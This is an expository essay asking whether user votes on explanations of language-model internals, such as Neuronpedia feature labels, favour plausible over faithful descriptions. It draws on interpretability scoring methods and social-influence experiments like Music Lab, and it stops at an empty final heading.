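# Do Votes on Explanations of AI Model Internals Reward Plausibility over Faithfulness?

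## How explanations of model internals are written, voted on and tested

A large language model turns the words it receives into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists layer by layer, and then predicts the next word. Training, rather than a programmer, determines these transformations, so even the model's developers cannot look up what a given part does. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to find out. They often pick one internal part of a model and attach a short description to it, such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s". They call this description an explanation, or a label.

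A single part of a model often collects several conflicting explanations. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts model internals together with their labels, has let its users vote on them. Users might pick the explanation that best describes the part, or the one that reads best, which may be wrong about the model. No published study has compared vote counts with experiments on the models, so there is only indirect evidence about which kind voters favor. Interpreting that evidence depends on what an explanation claims and how the claim can be checked.

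### Features and sparse autoencoders

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes new values for each one. The simplest unit to label is a neuron. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of labelling methods, defines a neuron as one of the intermediate values in a layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. A neuron is active on a token when its value is above zero.

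A single neuron is often hard to describe in one line because it is active on several unrelated kinds of text. The standard account is superposition, in which a model represents far more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over a combination of neurons. Each neuron therefore helps represent many concepts.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to undo the mixing. It converts the list of values at one point in the model into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. It then rebuilds the original list by adding up one fixed pattern for each non-zero entry. Training rewards a close reconstruction and penalises using many entries at once. Each entry, with its pattern, is called a feature. A feature is a direction in the model's internal space, and its strength varies from token to token. In studies of single neurons, "feature" refers to those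 too. Researchers hope that these features will match ideas a person can name, but the training procedure doesn't guarantee it.

One SAE on Neuronpedia, for an early layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, has 32,768 features. One of them, labeled "instances of the word 'vote' and related voting activities", is active on 0.004% of tokens, or about one in 25,000.

### From strongest examples to a sentence

To label a feature, a researcher runs the model over a large body of text, records how active the feature is on every token, and keeps the passages where it peaks, called the top-activating examples. A person or another language model then reads them, with the active tokens marked, and writes a short description of what they have in common. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) applied this method at scale, using GPT-4 to write an explanation for every neuron in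 GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, and to grade the explanations. Neuronpedia's methods descend from that work. In one of them, *np_acts-logits-general*, the labelling model sees 24 tokens around each peak and gets few instructions.

A few passages are rarely enough to determine a single description. If the passages with the strongest activations contain "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat", both "the word cat" and "cat after a colour word" fit them all. Only text outside the sample, such as "the cat sat down", can distinguish the two descriptions.

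Real feature pages contain many such pairs. For a feature in GPT-2 small, Neuronpedia lists a narrow explanation by GPT-3.5, "numerical keys followed by the word 'votes'", and a broad one by GPT-4o-mini, "numerical data or statistics related to votes and percentages". Another feature has the labels "mentions of votes and voting" and "occurrences of the word 'vote'", which look alike but differ on whether the feature is active on "voting". Some pairs differ only in style. Neuronpedia gives one feature the label "polls and voting-related actions" and also a full sentence about words that invite or report user votes, with examples in brackets. The longer label looks more thorough but means about the same thing.

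Rival explanations arise for several reasons. Feldhus and Kopf note that generated descriptions depend heavily on the prompt and on which model writes them. A feature with two unrelated triggers can also get two explanations, each covering only one trigger. And many labels are vague enough to overlap with neighbouring ones. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of OpenAI's neuron explanations. They ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers pizza ingredients, all Italian food, or both. A label this vague is hard to prove wrong, which makes it hard to test.

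### Plausibility and faithfulness

The usual definitions of plausibility and faithfulness come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model really does. The paper discusses explanations of a model's decisions, where a faithful explanation reflects the reasoning behind a prediction. A faithful feature label instead reflects the feature's role in the model, but the definitions otherwise carry over unchanged. They are still used, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), which treats the two as separate qualities and adds a third, utility, meaning whether the explanation helps its user reach a goal.

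An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a text generator that learns to justify a model's decisions by imitating human-written justifications. Its output will sound right, but nothing in the set-up ties it to how the model made those decisions. They think the worst outcome is a convincing but unfaithful explanation, such as one a judge might rely on when weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

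They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They conclude that human ratings of an explanation's quality measure plausibility, and that researchers should not use them in any test of faithfulness.

This claim is a little too strong for votes on features, because Neuronpedia voters have more than the explanation to go on. According to the site's guide, the page also shows the top-activating examples and has a box where users can enter new text to see whether the feature responds (Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*). Users can therefore test an explanation before voting, but they don't have to, and their votes count the same whether or not they do.

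Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a short explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and will fail on some inputs. One counterexample therefore shows very little, and it would be unfair to reject a label on that basis alone. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and on which inputs, than whether it is faithful at all.

For features, that amount has two components, which can come apart:

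- **Activation accuracy** is how well the explanation predicts when the feature is active and when it is not.
- **Causal accuracy** is how well it predicts what changes in the model's output when someone alters the feature.

They are kept separate because a model can encode information without using it. A thermometer follows the temperature of a room, but pushing the mercury up does not make the room warmer. Likewise, a feature may track dates perfectly while the rest of the model gets its date information from somewhere else.

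### One explanation, checked two ways

Huang and colleagues illustrate both kinds of check with a made-up example, the explanation "years between 2000 and 2003".

A feature's strongest passages might mention an election in 2000, a film from 2002 and a budget for 2003, with the year highlighted each time. A short explanation that names this range of years matches what is highlighted, and the odd, specific range suggests that someone looked closely. A reader can confirm in a few seconds that every passage fits. All of this would still be true if the feature were also active, somewhat less strongly, on "1987" or on prices.

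To test activation accuracy, Huang and colleagues treat the explanation as a set of strings, written ⟦E⟧, and the feature's activity on a string q as a number, a(q). The explanation then amounts to the claim that, for every string in a test set,

a(q) > 0 if and only if q ∈ ⟦E⟧.

The test set has to include both strings the explanation covers and strings it rules out. Their set contains the four years plus "pizza" and "$5.75". The explanation fails if the feature is inactive on a string the explanation covers or active on one it does not.

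Suppose the feature is active on "2000", "2001", "2002" and "pizza". The explanation covers four strings, and the feature is active on three of them, so precision is 3/4. The feature is active on four strings, and the explanation covers three of them, so recall is also 3/4. F1, the usual summary figure, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which here is 0.75.

Even this simple example is ambiguous, because English speakers disagree about whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003. Huang and colleagues decide that it does, and remark that "the explanations often need their own explanations".

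Measuring causal accuracy requires a task whose answer depends on the concept. Given the prompt "The year after 2002 is", a competent model continues with 2003. Given "The year after 2000 is", it continues with 2001. The experimenter runs the first prompt again, but replaces the feature's value with the one it had during the second. If the feature carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2003, the feature was not carrying the year, at least for this task.

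Huang and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention, and they score an explanation by the share of prompt pairs in which the answer changes as predicted. The model must solve the task without error, since otherwise a wrong answer could be the model's mistake rather than an effect of the swap. Success on even one task is strong evidence for the explanation, but failure is weaker evidence against it, because the explanation might still succeed on an untried task and a concept may be spread over so many neurons that changing one makes no visible difference.

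The causal test may be unfair to the label "Years between 2000 and 2003", which describes only the text that activates the feature, not the model's output. Its author saw only top-activating examples and had little basis for a claim about output. Still, people who want to use labels to edit or steer a model also read them as claims about its output.

The Llama feature for "vote" shows how much the two readings can differ. Its Neuronpedia page lists the tokens whose probability the feature most directly raises, and the top ones are "erdale", "arp" and "owing". These tokens don't refute the label, because a feature in an early layer affects the output mostly through later layers. But a reader can't learn from either the label or the token list what would happen to the model's text if someone turned the feature off.

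### Automated scores and interventions

Checking labels by hand is slow, so researchers mostly leave it to language models.

In **simulation**, a language model receives the explanation and some text, and predicts how active the feature is on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. OpenAI introduced this method in 2023, using GPT-4 to make the predictions. According to Huang and colleagues, each score uses ten passages, five top-activating and five random.

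**Detection** replaces the token-by-token guess with a simpler task, in which the language model is given the explanation and a set of passages and predicts which passages activate the feature.

In **fuzzing**, the language model is given a passage with certain tokens marked and uses the explanation to decide whether the feature is active on those tokens. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced both detection and fuzzing to make scoring cheaper.

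All of these grade activation accuracy. None of them touches the model's computation.

An **intervention** tests how a feature affects the model's output by changing the feature's value while the model is running. Ablation removes the feature, and steering turns it up or down. The swap in the year example copies in a value from another prompt. An explanation's causal accuracy is how well someone who knew only the explanation could have predicted the intervention's result.

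### Voting on Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia is the clearest case of people voting on explanations of model internals. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created it in summer 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. He soon turned it into a game for people with no technical background.

Each round showed the player one neuron and the passages that activated it most. The player either voted for a listed explanation or wrote a new one. The site had started the list with GPT-4's explanations from the OpenAI project. An automated simulation scorer evaluated each new explanation, at a cost of about $0.24. The founder paid for this out of personal savings, so the site limited each player to three new explanations a day, later raised to ten. Votes needed no scoring run and cost almost nothing.

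Some details of the design affect how votes can be interpreted. Players could vote for an explanation but not against one. The default view hid each explanation's author and score, while an advanced view showed both and let players test their own text. Skipping a neuron earned a point, so players had no reason to vote for a bad explanation just to keep playing. The site blocked exact duplicates but not near ones, so votes could split between "banana" and "bananas" and let a worse explanation win. Players could see existing explanations from the start, and some early players worried that this would sway them.

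The game gained pixel art, leaderboards, an item shop and a second mode in which players checked other people's explanations. By the end of its test period, it had collected more than 3,000 explanations from players and a little over 500 votes. Even if all the votes had gone to players' explanations rather than GPT-4's, that would be about one vote for every six explanations, so very few can have built up a meaningful lead.

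Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that users had written more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. This comparison uses the automated score, so it isn't evidence of which explanations voters preferred. Lin gives no vote total, and the last one the site made public was just over 500.

Lin closed the game in early 2024 because he thought it served only one part of one research question. Neuronpedia became a research tool built mainly around SAE features.

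Voting survived the change, but as a minor part of the site. Neuronpedia's undated guide to SAE features still tells users that they can vote for explanations and add their own. Its *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025), still online in 2026, mentions votes as a kind of contribution, warns against abuse of the "voting system", and says that the site may publicly credit contributions to users by name. But the site's 2026 homepage advertises search, steering, circuit graphs and an interface for programmers, and does not mention voting. The page for the Llama "vote" feature names the model that wrote the label and notes that a bot requested it. The page shows no vote count next to the label, perhaps only because nobody has voted.

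Language models now do almost all of the labelling. Lin said that Neuronpedia had more than 50 million explanations in March 2025. Players had written about 10,000, or roughly one in 5,000. Even if people had written ten times as many, models would still account for 99.8%. The obvious reason is cost. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. At such prices, a site can also redo all its labels. Neuronpedia's *Fall update* lists an automated refresh for Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs.

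The choice between rival labels still has practical consequences. Neuronpedia's search covers more than 50 million features and vectors, and one of its two modes matches queries to the text of explanations. A researcher using this mode to look for features about deception will find those whose labels mention something like deception. A mislabeled feature turns up in the wrong searches, and the researcher who needs it may never see it.

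## Three views of what votes select

Whether to trust the label with the most votes depends on what voting selects for. The three serious positions are that votes reward plausibility, that votes are a usable filter, and that voting is no worse than any other way of ranking explanations by reading them. Nobody has published a full argument about what votes on feature labels select for, but most parts of these positions appear in research on related questions or in what Neuronpedia's founder and early players wrote.

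### Votes reward plausibility

Voters see each candidate explanation and the passages where the feature is most active, but not how changing the feature affects the model's output. They can therefore judge an explanation only by how well it fits the passages and how well it reads. When several explanations fit equally well, the vote depends only on how well each one reads.

An example from OpenAI shows the problem, although it wasn't about votes. A neuron that is active on full stops might cause the rest of the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. A voter would see the same passages in both cases, and most people would probably vote for the capital-letter explanation because it seems more natural, whichever neuron they were looking at. One early Neuronpedia player made the same complaint about the game, saying that two neurons can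 respond to similar-looking tokens but play completely different roles.

Most labels on the site describe text rather than effects, so few contests look exactly like this one. But the passages that activate a feature most strongly are also a limited guide to its activity. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found that in image models, a neuron's impact on the output is spread fairly evenly over all inputs. So a label that fits the strongest inputs perfectly may cover only a small part of what the neuron does. This should apply less to SAE features, which are inactive on nearly all text, but even they have many weaker activations that a voter may never see.

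Several researchers have warned about appealing but wrong explanations, though they don't discuss votes. Huang and colleagues warn against adopting "incorrect (but perhaps intuitive and appealing) explanations", which could mislead people who use them for safety assessments or model editing. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern about language models that explain their own answers, and add that plausibility depends on the reader. Technical terms may convince a layperson of an explanation that a doctor would recognize as wrong, and many players of Neuronpedia's game were probably laypeople.

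Voters can now see some of a feature's effect, because current feature pages list the tokens that the feature most directly promotes. For a feature labelled "vote or votes" in layer 34 of Google's Gemma-2-27B, Neuronpedia lists "vote", "votes" and "voting" at the top, so a visitor can see that the feature pushes the model towards the word as well as responding to it. The list is much less helpful for features in early layers, such as the Llama "vote" feature, so the argument that voters don't see a feature's effect is strongest for those.

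### Votes are a usable filter

Neuronpedia's founder wanted the site to become the Wikipedia for neurons, and one early player compared it to Foldit, an online game where the public works on protein folding. They were mainly enthusiastic about people writing explanations together, but the same optimism supports voting on them.

Rejecting a bad explanation is much easier than writing a good one. One early player could tell that the automatic label "words related to expressing personal emotions or feelings" didn't fit a neuron at all, but struggled to find a better one. In comments on Neuronpedia, one user disagreed with an explanation because the passages seemed to be about a specific feature of a building, such as its storey or condition. Another thought a neuron needed two explanations. People can also notice context that an automated scorer misses. The founder complained that the scorer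 often gave a higher score to "the word 'cat'" even when every top passage had a colour before the cat, which a person would see in seconds.

Players were willing to do this kind of checking. In *Neuronpedia*, a series of updates on a funding site, Lin counted about 10,000 verifications, in which a player judged whether an existing explanation was accurate. Only about 500 votes are on record.

One player suggested that the site save money by running its automated scorer only on explanations that voters had already ranked highly. This would work even if voters could only reject the obvious failures and not identify the best explanation, because a filter only has to improve on picking an explanation at random.

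The other part of the case is that many judges cancel each other's mistakes. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that paid online workers were wrong about 13% of the time when asked whether a concept, such as a lizard, was present in an image. If their errors were independent, a majority of three would be wrong about 4.6% of the time, and a majority of nine 0.3%. *Beyond Top Activations*, a later version of the work, reports needing about a third as many ratings per image when the ratings are weighted with a statistical model of rater error.

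These figures overstate how reliable voting on explanations is. The workers answered a question with a known answer, about concepts the researchers had picked for being unambiguous. Choosing the best of several explanations is harder, and voters may all err in the same direction, in which case adding voters doesn't help. Neuronpedia also had far too few votes for individual errors to cancel out much.

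Better support comes from OpenAI's 2023 project. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability*, their course notes on the project, that people preferred the explanations with higher automated scores, and that the automated score was a reasonable stand-in for a more resource-intensive test called ablation scoring. In that test, researchers replace a neuron's real activity with the activity that a language model predicted from the explanation. They then compare how much the output changes with how much it changes when they set the neuron to its average value. Human preference therefore tracks a score that also tracks a causal measure.

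Even if preference correlates with the automated score at 0.7, and the automated score correlates with the ablation score at 0.7, the correlation between preference and the ablation score could be zero. Ablation scoring does alter the model, but it mainly tests whether the explanation predicts the neuron's activity well enough to keep the output intact. The label "full stops" could get a perfect score without telling the reader whether the neuron signals capital letters or counts sentences.

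### Any ranking from activations has the same blind spot

The problem may be mostly the evidence that voters see, rather than voting itself. If people and language models judge explanations from the same evidence, replacing one with the other won't add the missing information.

The best support for this is Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They show that evaluations from 19 earlier studies, which look very different, nearly all have the same form. Each one compares two lists:

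- **a**, how active the neuron is on each input;
- **c**, how strongly the concept in the explanation is present in each input, according to some judge.

The explanation's score is some function s(a, c) of two lists, neither of which contains anything about the model's output. The formula is the same whether the judge is a paid worker, a labelled dataset or GPT-4.

A poor choice of inputs makes the problem worse. Showing raters only the inputs that activate a neuron most may be the most common kind of human evaluation, but it measures only recall, the share of active inputs that the explanation covers. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that is active on pets and a test set of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Overlap here means the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the explanation, divided by the number that do at least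 one.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall can't distinguish "pet" from "animal". A judge who sees only the dogs and the cat can't rule out "animal", because that would take a counterexample, such as a bear that leaves the neuron inactive. Of the 18 measures that Oikarinen and colleagues tested, only five reliably detected both labels that were too broad and labels that were too narrow. The common practice of mixing top-activating inputs with a few random ones failed this test.

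Automated scoring also has weaknesses that don't involve voters. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports a rule that beats the language-model scorers on Neuronpedia's stored tests without using the explanation.

Labels can also be accurate and still fail to identify a feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features that experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels, and "plural nouns" appeared on 101 features. If two features have the same label and are active on the same texts, any score based only on label and activity will be the same for both, even if the model uses them differently. McCann expects selection by such a score to favour generic explanations, which are true of a whole group of features. This is a version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being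 a good measure once people optimise for it. McCann argues for this effect but does not demonstrate it experimentally, and some features may share a label because the model represents the same thing in several places.

If the evidence matters more than the judge, people and machines should produce similar rankings. Oikarinen and colleagues ranked five methods of explaining image-model neurons, once with an automated scorer and once with paid workers, who saw a wide range of inputs rather than just those that activated the neuron most strongly. For one model the two rankings were identical. For the other, when the workers' ratings were combined without using the automated scores, the best and worst methods kept their places but one method moved from fourth to second. EleutherAI also found that language models' explanations of SAE features resemble people's. This is decent evidence that people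 and machines agree, although neither result concerns votes between rival labels for a single feature.

One of the two parts of this blind spot can be fixed by showing judges, whether people or models, weakly active and inactive passages, which would let them see that the label "animal" is wrong. But no selection of passages will show what the feature does to the output. That requires an intervention, or at least some information about the output. Since May 2025, Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits* method has provided some of this information by also showing the labelling model the tokens that the feature most directly promotes.

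This position leaves out a difference between the tasks. An automated scorer has to predict where a feature will be active, and a wrong prediction lowers the score however well the explanation reads. A voter only has to pick the best explanation, so the vote can reflect personal taste or copying of other voters, which a prediction task leaves no room for. Voting could therefore add its own errors to those it shares with automated scoring.

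### How much selecting on plausibility costs

Some simple arithmetic helps to compare the positions. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the quantities involved.

Suppose every explanation has a plausibility P and a faithfulness F, on scales where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Let them be jointly normal with correlation r. Then

F = rP + √(1 − r²) × E,

where E covers everything about faithfulness that plausibility doesn't reveal. E is independent of P and averages zero, so choosing the most plausible explanation does nothing to improve it. The winner's expected faithfulness is therefore r times its expected plausibility. For the best of five random draws, expected plausibility is 1.16 standard deviations.

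Now suppose voters also follow each other, and that this adds random noise with the same variance as plausibility to the votes. The correlation between votes and faithfulness falls from r to r/√2, so the expected gain falls by about 29%.

| Correlation r | Expected faithfulness of winner | The same, with herding noise | Chance that winner is less faithful than average (no herding) |
|---|---|---|---|
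| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | about 36% |
| 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.66 | about 12% |

People who see votes as a filter need voting to beat a random choice, and it does even at r = 0.3. But a random choice has an expected faithfulness of 0, and a perfect judge of faithfulness would reach 1.16. Voting achieves only 30% of that improvement, and more than a third of the winners are less faithful than average.

Adding candidates makes the winner more faithful, but it also widens the gap between how faithful the winner looks and how faithful it is. With 50 explanations instead of five, the winner's expected plausibility rises to 2.25, but at r = 0.3 its expected faithfulness rises only to 0.67.

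The correlation between plausibility and faithfulness also depends on which explanations are compared. Across all possible explanations, including nonsense, the two might be closely related. But voters usually choose between explanations that already sound reasonable, particularly on a site that started its lists with GPT-4's attempts. If r is 0.8 over all explanations and voters see only the most plausible tenth, the correlation among those is only about 0.48. So voters could be good at rejecting bad explanations and still be poor at choosing between plausible ones. Optimists and pessimists about voting may disagree partly because they have different sets of explanations in mind.

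### Arbitrary winners and biased winners

The calculation treats herding as noise. A shared taste is different, and the difference matters more than the size of either.

If voters had no preference between "mentions of votes and voting" and "occurrences of the word 'vote'", but tended to follow whoever voted first, the label that got the first vote would usually win. The result would be arbitrary, and over thousands of features the winners would show no consistent pattern, because a fluent label would be as likely as a clumsy one to get the first vote.

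If voters ignore each other but all prefer labels that tell an intuitive story, adding voters only makes the result more certain, and a second vote from scratch would produce the same winner. Only this kind of error would make labels converge on intuitive stories, so that over thousands of features the winning labels became more intuitive than the features themselves.

Missing evidence can also bias which explanations win, even if style doesn't influence any judge. If every judge sees only top-activating examples, none has grounds to reject a label for being too broad.

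| Source of error | Effect of adding voters | Result of a second vote | Pattern across many features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | They cancel | Usually the same, unless the vote was close | None |
| Herding alone | Later voters copy the early lead | Often a different winner | None |
| Shared taste for fluency | None | Usually the same winner | Intuitive, well-written labels win |
| Same missing evidence | None | Usually the same winner | Labels that are too broad survive |

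These causes can combine. If the first few voters prefer fluent explanations, herding will amplify that preference and bias the result. Evidence of herding therefore shows that votes favour intuitive stories only if there is also evidence that the early votes lean that way.

A shared taste is not always harmful. Its effect depends on whether it favours the more faithful of the competing labels. People who see two dogs and a cat will probably choose "pet" over "animal", and be right, because they expect a description to be as specific as the examples allow. The same expectation would mislead them into choosing "years between 2000 and 2003" for a feature that is active on every year. Untrained voters may also prefer simple descriptions. Oikarinen and colleagues caution that paid workers in their crowdsourcing study might favour these over descriptions that require specialist knowledge.

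### Where the views disagree

The three positions agree that voters work from incomplete evidence. They disagree about facts that experiments could settle:

- Do early votes change which explanation wins? If so, many winners are arbitrary and the errors of a large crowd won't cancel. Experiments that plant early votes can measure this.
- Can careful voters tell from a feature's strongest examples that an explanation is wrong? The case for votes as a filter requires that they often can, at least when the explanation is badly wrong.
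- When two explanations fit the examples equally well, do people choose the more fluent one even if it is wrong? Studies of persuasive but false explanations bear on this. If people don't, the case that votes reward plausibility loses its main source of bias.
- Do highly ranked explanations predict what happens when someone alters the feature? An early warning is that neurons that Huang and colleagues selected by their GPT-4 explanations had about as much causal effect as randomly selected ones on most tasks.
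- Given the same passages, do voters and automated scorers choose the same explanations? If they do, and both fail causal tests equally often, then voting isn't the special problem. If voters do worse, it is part of the problem, and if they do better, the site lost something useful when it moved away from them.

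## Whether early votes decide which explanation wins

Nobody has planted votes on feature labels to see whether later voters follow them, but researchers have run this kind of experiment with songs, news comments, petitions and quiz questions. In nearly all of these experiments, early votes sway the people who vote next. Whether early votes also decide the final winner depends mainly on how strongly people follow a lead and how much they would have preferred the other option without that influence.

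### Music Lab

The best-known of these experiments is Music Lab, an online music market that Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built for *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Most of its 14,341 participants came from a website popular with American teenagers. Each saw a menu of 48 songs, could listen to as many as they liked, rated each one they played from one to five stars, and could then download it for free. The researchers chose obscure bands and showed the list to a student-radio DJ and a music editor, who recognised none of the names.

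A random fifth of the participants, the independent group, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others each entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads, the same songs and the same sort of people, so any large difference between worlds at the end came from chance, amplified by people following each other.

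The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first run, the songs appeared in a grid, randomly ordered for each participant. In the second, they appeared in a single column, and in the eight worlds the most downloaded song was at the top.

A song's success is its market share *m*, meaning its downloads divided by all downloads in that world. To measure inequality, the researchers used the Gini coefficient, which economists apply to incomes. For S songs whose shares add up to 1, it is

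G = (1/2S) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ|.

The inequality measure is 0 when all songs have the same share and close to 1 when one song has everything. Unpredictability is the difference in a song's share between two worlds, averaged over all pairs of worlds and then over all songs. For the independent group, the comparison is between random halves of the group instead.

The inequality figures below come from *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009), and the unpredictability figures come from *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012).

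| | Random grid | Ranked list |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality, counts hidden | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Inequality, counts visible | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Unpredictability, counts hidden | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Unpredictability, counts visible | 0.008 | 0.013 |

In the ranked list, a song's share of downloads differed between two worlds by 1.3 percentage points on average, which is more than half the average song's share of about 2.1% (1/48). Chance explains only about 0.4 points of that difference.

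Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Knowing every song's share in the independent group would have improved predictions of the shares in a ranked-list world by only 16% over guessing that all songs would do equally well.

However, the scatter had no consistent direction. When Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank over the eight worlds, the averages from the two runs correlated at 0.93, and average success followed quality closely. We would expect this pattern from herding alone.

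### Popularity, position and attention

The ranked list made the counts easier to see and also moved popular songs to the top of the page. In the grid, participants had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song and a 7% chance of listening to an average one. In the ranked list, these figures were nearly 50% and about 5%. Krumme and colleagues found that people clicked more on songs near the top even when the order was random, so position alone explains part of this effect. A site that sorts explanations by votes gives the leading explanation the same advantage.

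Krumme and colleagues also argue that the counts affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had listened to it. Their evidence is indirect. A simulation in which counts influenced only the choice of what to listen to reproduced the inequality and unpredictability of the real market fairly well. The raw figures leave some room for doubt. In the ranked-list run, people who could see the counts downloaded 40% of the songs they played, compared with 38% in the independent group. The counts may have led them to better songs or made the songs seem better.

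If Krumme and colleagues are right, much of Music Lab's effect shouldn't carry over to explanations, because voters can easily read all five short labels, while nobody can listen to 48 songs in a few minutes. The effect could still return among careful voters, since testing a label by typing in new sentences takes some effort, and a voter who tests only one will probably test the one with the most votes.

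The 2009 replication supports the view that attention matters. Salganik and Watts recruited 2,930 people by emailing participants in an unrelated earlier study. This group was older, more male and more international, and it listened to about twice as many songs per person. Inequality was about as high as before, but unpredictability was lower. The researchers suspect that good songs were less likely to escape notice because people tried more songs. The result is tentative because there were only two worlds to compare.

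The replication also showed how much the crowd's make-up matters. The acoustic ballad "Life's Mystery" finished in the bottom half in six of the eight ranked-list worlds, but came fifth and sixth in the two worlds of older listeners. Average ranks in the two sets of worlds had a correlation of only 0.52. Changing the crowd affected which songs won far more consistently than herding did, and the same could be true of a board where machine-learning researchers replaced casual players.

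### One planted vote

Early leads arose on their own in Music Lab, but Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) created them in *Social Influence Bias* with a single vote, the smallest lead possible. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 new comments on a news-discussion site to receive an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote.

The next person to see a comment with a planted up-vote was 32% more likely to up-vote it too, and these comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average. Planted down-votes attracted further down-votes, but they also prompted other readers to correct them with up-votes, and the two effects cancelled out.

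A planted vote might work just by drawing attention to a comment. Taylor reports in a blog post about the experiment, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, that planted votes did bring in more voters. But the share of up-votes within groups of users also changed, and the researchers found little evidence that planted votes attracted a different kind of voter. They concluded that at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

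According to MIT News, herding appeared in some subjects (politics, business, and culture and society) but not in others (economics, IT, general news and "fun"). Labels for model internals seem closer to IT than to politics, so votes on them may be less prone to herding. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows why the subjects differed.

A more important difference is that a reader of the news site could up-vote two comments in the same thread, whereas a player of Neuronpedia's game chose one explanation from a list. So even if a false up-vote raises a comment's score by 25%, that does not show that one can make the worse of two explanations win. Neuronpedia's lack of down-votes may matter less than it seems, because readers of the news site could have used down-votes to cancel the false up-votes, and on average they didn't.

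### Leads that correct themselves

In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) makes the main case against a lasting effect of early votes, arguing that people do follow each other, but usually too weakly to keep a worse option in front. A lead can last only if new voters back the leader at least as often as earlier voters did.

Suppose that 15% of people would choose A over B if nobody influenced them, but that 95% of the first voters happen to choose A. The next group might compromise between their own taste and the crowd's, and choose A 55% of the time. If this group is as large as the first, A's overall share falls to 75%. Each later group sees a smaller lead for A and chooses it less often, until B overtakes A.

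Van de Rijt found this pattern in the data of several earlier experiments. In Solomon Asch's studies from the 1950s, people who heard everyone else give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line repeated it 37% of the time. When one other person gave the right answer, the figure fell to 9%. In a later experiment, 67% of people signed a petition when shown that it had more than a million signatures, compared with 62% when shown that it had fewer than a hundred.

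The Music Lab results fit too. Van de Rijt split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared each half with the independent group's ranking. The later half was closer to that ranking in 15 of the 16 worlds. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78 in the grid run and from 0.57 to 0.66 in the ranked-list run. If people had ignored the counts, the later correlations would have been about 0.79 and 0.75. Van de Rijt describes the correction as nearly complete in both runs, but that is more accurate for the grid.

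Another Music Lab experiment, published in 2008, provided a harder test by inverting the popularity ranking partway through. The most and least popular songs swapped ranks and download counts, as did the second most and second least popular, and so on through 24 pairs. The false counts raised downloads of the worse songs. But van de Rijt reanalysed the 20 pairs where the inversion had favoured the worse song, and found that song's advantage shrank in every pair. Among the later participants, the song ranked first before the inversion beat the one ranked last by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and by 99 to 58 in the other.

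None of these experiments ran long enough to show where the process would end. Van de Rijt therefore ran a larger one, with seven choices between two options, including wallpapers, pieces of music, imaginary election candidates and a visual puzzle. Fake votes gave the less appealing option about 93% of the total at the start. The first hundred participants chose it about half the time, and later participants chose it less often. In all seven cases, the other option eventually took the lead.

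Such a recovery needs many voters. If the worse option leads by 120 votes to 8 and 60% of later voters choose the better one, the two draw level after about 560 more votes in total. Neuronpedia's game had recorded fewer votes than that overall.

It also needs voters who can see the alternatives. In a variant of the experiment, van de Rijt showed each participant only the options that two randomly chosen predecessors had picked, so participants had no choice when both had picked the same one. The worse option stayed ahead in two of the seven cases in this variant. A site that displayed only the leading explanation would create a similar problem, because visitors would rarely see any others to vote for.

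### Leads that last

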